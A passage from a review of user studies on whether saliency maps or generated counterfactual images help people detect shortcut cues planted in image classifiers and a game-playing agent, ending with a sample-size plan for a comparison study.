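One reason is that people judge a classifier mainly by its predictions. In the 2020 study, participants rejected a classifier with random labels, one with a reset final layer and one tested on unfamiliar breeds, mostly because the predictions were wrong. A classifier that relies on a shortcut predicts correctly on images with the usual cue, so its predictions there don't reveal the problem. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the task may have encouraged participants to focus on predictions, since people who know the breeds can check them. On X-rays, a layperson would have to rely more on the heatmaps.

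Heatmaps also help little when the cue and the causal feature occupy the same pixels. A face-recognition model should look at the face, so heat there looks reassuring whether or not the model has learned to handle faces turned to the side. This may be why participants could not pick out the fair model. The dog backgrounds were easier because they occupied separate pixels, so heat outside the dog clearly indicated a problem.

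Even when a heatmap highlights the right region, the viewer still has to work out which property of that region the classifier uses. *FaceX* (2024), which summarises the behaviour of classifiers that recognise facial attributes, includes an example of a gender classifier that uses lipstick as a shortcut. An ordinary heatmap for such a classifier would probably highlight the mouth. A viewer might attribute this to lipstick, the shape of the lips, a smile or a moustache, and some of these would seem acceptable evidence of gender. Blur is even harder to identify, since few people would look at a highlighted background and conclude that its sharpness was the problem.

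People may also study heatmaps one at a time, although a shortcut is a pattern across many images. In the study by Im and colleagues, 38.9% of participants who saw heatmaps only with the examples said they compared new images with similar examples, compared with about 6% of those who also saw heatmaps with the test questions. SpRAy's clusters are meant to make patterns across images easier to see.

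### Where saliency maps work well

Saliency maps work best when the shortcut is a small, visible mark away from the object, such as a hospital tag. The similarity scores show that several methods can locate such a mark, and heatmaps also located the blue square and the watermark in CelebA. A person who sees heat on a logo in the corner of a portrait can conclude that the classifier shouldn't be using it, even without knowing exactly which property of the logo matters.

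Heatmaps also take little compute. A gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the version of SmoothGrad in the 2022 study needed 50 noisy copies of the image. An auditor can make heatmaps for a whole dataset in the time SCE needs for a modest number of counterfactuals. Heatmaps also avoid the misses and false alarms that a diffusion model can cause.

Once an auditor suspects a particular region, a computer can check it automatically. *Towards Fairness for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes the inside–outside ratio, which divides the relevance inside a box by the relevance outside it. If the box is drawn around the corner that contains a tag, a high ratio would identify the affected images. To rule out a false alarm, the auditor could then paste the tag onto other images and count how many predictions change, as in the spurious score.

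The fairest standard for the watermark counterfactuals would be the share of people who correctly name a small tag after seeing heatmaps. The two studies by Adebayo and colleagues report how participants rated the classifiers, but not how many named the cue.

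## What people find with counterfactuals, and the comparison with saliency maps

Sixt and colleagues asked people which features a classifier used. The classifier was trained on the Two4Two animals and relies clearly on colour and a little on block shape, so their user study is one of the closest tests of whether counterfactuals help people find planted cues. However, the counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network, not a diffusion model, and no group saw saliency maps. Other researchers have compared counterfactuals with saliency maps, but on a task without a planted cue.

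### The Two4Two user study

Before collecting data, Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses, statistical tests and rules for excluding participants. They first gave 50 people only images and the network's scores, to check that the task left room for improvement. Of the 43 people whose answers they kept, 86% recognised that the network used the legs, but only 49% that it used colour.

The main study had 240 participants, 80 in each of three groups. Every participant saw a grid of 50 images, in ten rows of five, and all the grids explained the same network:

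- The baseline group saw ordinary images sorted by the network's score. The columns ran from animals it confidently classed as Peekies to those it confidently classed as Stretchies.
- The counterfactual group saw one animal per row in five versions, each edited to produce a different score.
- The concept group saw five images per row with some regions highlighted. Each row stood for a concept, a pattern that recurs in the network's internal activations.

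The network turns an image x into features z = φ(x) and computes the score f(x) = w · z + b. To make a counterfactual, the researchers moved the features along w and ran the network backwards:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw).

This changes the score by α(w · w), so they could choose α to reach the score they wanted.

Sixt and colleagues recruited people online who spoke fluent English and had an academic degree. Participants watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and then marked each of five features as relevant or irrelevant to the network, giving a written reason. The legs, colour and shape were relevant, while the background and posture were not. Each correct answer earned a bonus of £0.40. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

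| Shown to participants | People analysed | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Sorted images | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

(The paper's text gives 31.7% as the overall accuracy for concepts, but the five features average 32.2%.)

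Sixt and colleagues predicted that counterfactuals would beat the sorted images, but the difference in overall accuracy was not significant (p = 0.441). On this measure, an auditor who sorts images by score would do about as well without generating counterfactuals.

The results for single features look better for counterfactuals, but they are less certain because the researchers did not preregister these comparisons. After correction for eight tests, the counterfactual group did better than the baseline group on legs (p < 0.001) and colour (p = 0.033), but worse on background (p = 0.033).

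Some of the improvement may have come from people being more willing to call any feature relevant. Averaged over the three relevant features, 91% of the counterfactual group correctly called them relevant, compared with 79% of the baseline group. For the two irrelevant features, 25% of the counterfactual group wrongly called them relevant, compared with 17% of the baseline group.

The exclusions may also have favoured counterfactuals. The researchers removed 18 people from the counterfactual group and 9 from the baseline group. If all of them had guessed on colour, the counterfactual group's lead would have been about 17 percentage points instead of 23.

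Results also varied between samples. In the first study, 74.4% of people with sorted images answered correctly about shape, compared with 93.0% in the main study. Since groups given the same kind of explanation differed by almost 20 points, it would be risky to compare Sixt and colleagues' results with those of a separate study on saliency maps.

### Why colour became easier and the background harder

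The colour cue is hard to find in the sorted images because the animals differ in every feature at once, and colour predicts the class only where the position of the legs is ambiguous. Many participants expected a relevant feature to separate the classes in every image, so when they saw blue animals of both kinds, they concluded that colour didn't matter. Most of them missed the cue. A row of counterfactuals makes the comparison easier because it shows the same animal changing colour as the score changes.

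The background became harder to judge because the counterfactuals changed it slightly, on average by about a tenth as much as they changed the animal's colour. In their written answers, 29 people said the background stayed the same and 21 said it changed. Of those 21, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and nine thought the change was too small to matter. Thirteen people in the group got the background wrong, so this slight change explains nearly all of the errors.

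Those 12 people had seen a real change in the pictures, but the feature that changed has no consistent effect on the network's score, so this was a false alarm. Diffusion counterfactuals could cause more of these errors, since denoising can also change irrelevant details. SCE's step of undoing unneeded changes might help, but nobody seems to have tested this with users.

The nine people who dismissed the change were right, but in another audit the same reasoning could lead them to ignore a real shortcut, such as a watermark that fades only slightly in the counterfactuals. Seeing a control classifier's counterfactuals as well could help viewers judge such faint changes.

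The researchers also gave participants a list of five features to judge, an advantage that real auditors lack. Someone who sees "colour" on a list will look at the colours, but an auditor has to think of the watermark or the hospital's staining without a prompt.

The concept group's task was the most similar to reading saliency maps, because participants also had to interpret highlighted regions. They scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and 81% wrongly called the background relevant. The highlights often covered the whole animal, and one participant wrote that this "could be because of color, shape or rotation". Saliency maps can leave the same uncertainty. However, the concepts correlated only weakly with the network's score, whereas a saliency map explains a particular prediction, so the concept group's result is a poor guide to how people would have done with saliency maps.

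### Counterfactual X-rays and heatmaps

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared counterfactuals with saliency maps. They trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, where the main sign is opacity, a clouding of the lungs. They did not plant a cue, so the study measures how well people understood a classifier that was probably using a legitimate feature.

Their counterfactuals came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. They used two generators, one to make healthy lungs look diseased and one to do the reverse. For an image x that the classifier calls healthy, they added the term

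‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖²

to the training loss, where G(x) is the edited image and C gives the probabilities of "healthy" and "pneumonia". The term is smallest when the classifier is certain that the edited image shows pneumonia. With this term and its counterpart for the opposite direction, 94.7% of the edits flipped the classifier's label, compared with 37.8% without them.

Most of the 118 people in the analysis had never worked in health care. Each person saw either counterfactuals, heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), or heatmaps made with LIME. They looked at 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had misdiagnosed, and predicted the classifier's diagnosis for each. A slider blended the original X-ray into the counterfactual or the heatmap.

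People predicted the diagnoses much better with counterfactuals than with LRP or LIME heatmaps. Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, was 1.47 compared with LRP and 1.55 compared with LIME. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the average person with counterfactuals would have done better than about 93% of the people with heatmaps.

But the task favoured counterfactuals, because each one indirectly revealed the classifier's diagnosis. The generator always moves an X-ray towards the opposite diagnosis, so if the lungs become cloudier as the slider moves, the classifier must have called the original healthy. A participant who learned this rule could predict the diagnosis without working out which features of the original had led to it. The heatmaps didn't reveal the diagnosis in this way, because they showed only which regions had supported it.

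Mertes and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the classifier recognised pneumonia and healthy lungs, which is closer to what an auditor does. Participants got points for mentioning opacity or clarity, and fewer points for mentioning contrast. Those shown counterfactuals again scored higher, with d = 0.85 compared with LRP and d = 0.66 compared with LIME. Participants shown heatmaps often named places such as the abdomen, spine or armpits.

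These answers support the expectation that counterfactuals are better than heatmaps at showing which property matters. Healthy and cloudy lungs occupy the same part of the X-ray, so people can learn little about the diagnosis from location alone. Mertes and colleagues suspect that this helped their method and caution against assuming the same advantage when a decision depends on the presence or position of an object. A pasted tag is such a cue, and heatmaps may do just as well on it.

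The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either method helped. Mertes and colleagues also wanted edits strong enough for non-experts to see, so they trained the generator to maximize the classifier's confidence in the new diagnosis. SCE stops once the classifier's score passes a threshold, which may make its changes harder to notice.

### A game-playing agent with a planted flaw

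In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could find a flaw planted in a game-playing agent rather than an image classifier. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, a video game in which a ship shoots at approaching aliens, but hid the part of the screen showing the ship from one agent. After long training, this flawed agent scored almost as well as the normal one.

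Sixty people, in two groups of 30, played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next they studied 20 screenshots with explanations, ten for each agent, and answered the questions again.

One group saw counterfactuals from an autoencoder, which edited screenshots so that the agent would choose a different move. The other group saw the most similar real screenshot, out of 25 million frames of play, in which the agent had chosen a different move. Both groups also saw the differences from the original screenshot highlighted in colour.

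| Explanation | Chose the flawed agent, before and after | Also identified its flaw, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactuals | 57%, 90% | 0%, 60% |
| Similar real screenshots | 63%, 47% | 0%, 17% |

(One passage of the paper says that both kinds of explanation helped people to choose the flawed agent, but the counts show a decline for the real screenshots.)

A second chance to answer can't explain the improvement, because people with real screenshots also had one and did worse. Someone guessing would pick the right agent and the right flaw 12.5% of the time, so the real screenshots hardly helped anyone identify the flaw. Those screenshots often differed from the original in many ways at once, with extra aliens or a restarted game. The generated pictures sometimes lost small objects or had blurred areas, but they stayed close to the original, which seems to have mattered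 more than perfect realism.

The task was easier than an ordinary audit. Participants knew that one of the two agents was flawed and that there were only four possible flaws. They also saw a chart of their own earlier answers before deciding, and several said it had influenced them. Olson and colleagues used a stronger editing setting for the flawed agent to make its changes more visible, so some people may have noticed a difference in the pictures' style. That would help them tell which agent was flawed more than it would help them identify the flaw.

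The flaw also produced different evidence than a shortcut would. The flawed agent's counterfactuals never moved the ship, so participants had to notice that an expected change was missing, whereas an auditor looking for a watermark shortcut has to notice that something irrelevant has changed. The study therefore shows that generated counterfactuals can help non-experts find a hidden fault, but not that the same people would find a shortcut.

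The coloured highlights may have helped a lot. When participants with generated counterfactuals rated what had helped them on each screenshot, they most often said they had relied mostly on the highlights. A comparison with saliency maps should therefore show the counterfactual group highlighted differences, as Delzer and Bender did for the watermark. Otherwise, only the saliency-map group would have coloured regions to guide their eyes.

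### Finding a cue and liking an explanation

People can like or trust an explanation without learning what the classifier uses. In the pneumonia study, people with LIME heatmaps were much worse at predicting the classifier's diagnoses than people with counterfactuals, but trusted it about as much. Sixt and colleagues found in pilot studies that people judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Ratings of whether a classifier should go into use, like those Adebayo and colleagues collected for saliency maps, may therefore underestimate how many people noticed the cue.

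Confidence is another measure that can mislead. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*, a short study from 2023, two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 of a classifier's predictions, once with conventional heatmaps and once with a counterfactual. Counterfactuals raised their confidence in correct positive predictions and had no significant effect on their confidence in false positives. This is useful for a radiologist deciding whether to accept a diagnosis. But a classifier can reach a correct diagnosis by recognising the hospital, and a good explanation should then make the radiologist less confident.

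Judging counterfactuals by clinical relevance has a similar problem. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) asked radiologists whether counterfactual X-rays were clinically relevant. A counterfactual that removed a hospital's tag and left the lungs unchanged would be clinically irrelevant but exactly what an auditor needs to see.

Two studies with diffusion models do not show whether people can use the generated images to find a shortcut. *Diffexplainer* (2024) describes a method that generates images to show what a classifier responds to in general, instead of editing a particular photograph. It includes a user study and a test with a planted ethnicity bias, but reports them separately, so success on the planted bias does not show that people could find it. Participants in the DiG-IN user study answered questions about the quality of the generated images, which people can do without knowing whether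 the classifier relies on a shortcut.

People may even prefer edits that hide the cue. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) asked people to explain a classifier's mistakes on handwritten digits and simple drawings by creating their own counterfactuals. People made larger changes than the algorithms did, and their images were closer to typical members of the other class. If viewers like the same kind of edit, they might prefer one that turns a green 3 into a neat red 8 to one that only turns the 3 red, even though the second is more informative.

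### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have planted a shortcut in an image classifier and compared how many people find it with diffusion counterfactuals and with saliency maps, though one could exist in a medical or human–computer interaction journal. User tests of counterfactuals are uncommon in general. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey in which 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user evaluation, and only 7% tested competing methods against each other.

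*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes the missing study through an example but reports no results. In the example, a team wants to detect models that rely on a false correlation between two objects. The team first trains models with and without the correlation and scores the explanations by computer. It then asks data scientists to identify the models that rely on the correlation, using either counterfactuals or Grad-CAM heatmaps. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) still does not test whether clinicians consider its counterfactuals useful for auditing models, and leaves this to future work.

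The comparison should include a group that sees only images sorted by the classifier's score. In the Two4Two study, this simple method did about as well overall as counterfactuals. If both counterfactuals and saliency maps failed to beat it, the difference between them would matter little.

A study of tabular data gives another reason to include such a group. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with help from an AI model. Neither ordinary counterfactuals nor feature importance scores significantly improved their estimates compared with no explanation. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values for each feature did, although the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

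A series of images in which a watermark gradually fades as the score falls could be easier to interpret than a single pair of one original and one edit. The rows in the Two4Two study showed how an animal changed across five scores, but the study does not test this comparison because it had no group that saw single pairs.

The researchers should first ask participants to name the cue without giving them a list, then ask about specific features. They should show counterfactuals chosen at random, including failures, because a few attractive examples would look better than what an auditor normally sees. They should test at least one pasted tag and one cue such as colour or opacity, since saliency maps probably do best on the tag and worst on the other kind of cue.

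### How many people the comparison needs

The colour result from the Two4Two study gives a rough idea of the sample size. Suppose that 82.3% of people would find a cue with one explanation and 59.2% with the other. For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is approximately

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

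p̄ is 0.7075, so the two square roots are about 0.643 and 0.622. The numerator is (1.26 + 0.52)², or about 3.18, and the denominator is 0.231², or about 0.053, which gives about 60 people per group.

If the researchers test five features separately, the simplest way to keep the overall risk of a false positive near 5% is to lower the threshold for each test to 1%. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.58 and the required sample to about 90 people per group. They should also recruit extra people to allow for exclusions. If they had to exclude 20%, as Sixt and colleagues did, they would need to recruit about 75 people per group to keep 60, or about 113 to keep 90.

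Even 90 may be too few, because the colour result is probably an overestimate. It stood out among five features in one study, and such results tend to shrink in repeat studies. If the true difference were half as large, each group would need about 270 people at the 5% level.

The false alarms in the Two4Two study also show why some participants should judge a control classifier. Otherwise, a group could do well by blaming every feature. Suppose 10% of people wrongly named the cue when they judged the control, whichever explanation they saw. A study would then need about 85 people in each of four groups, one for each combination of explanation and classifier, to show that one explanation increases correct answers by 23 percentage points more than it increases false alarms.

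Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one kind of explanation with their sorted images would cost about £1,400. Generating the counterfactuals should also be manageable, since every participant in a group can see the same 50.

All 240 participants in the main Two4Two study judged the same network, so recruiting more people would not show whether the result holds for other classifiers. Another network trained on the same images might use colour more, or produce clearer counterfactuals. The researchers should therefore train several networks for each cue, confirm that each network uses its cue, and divide the participants among them.
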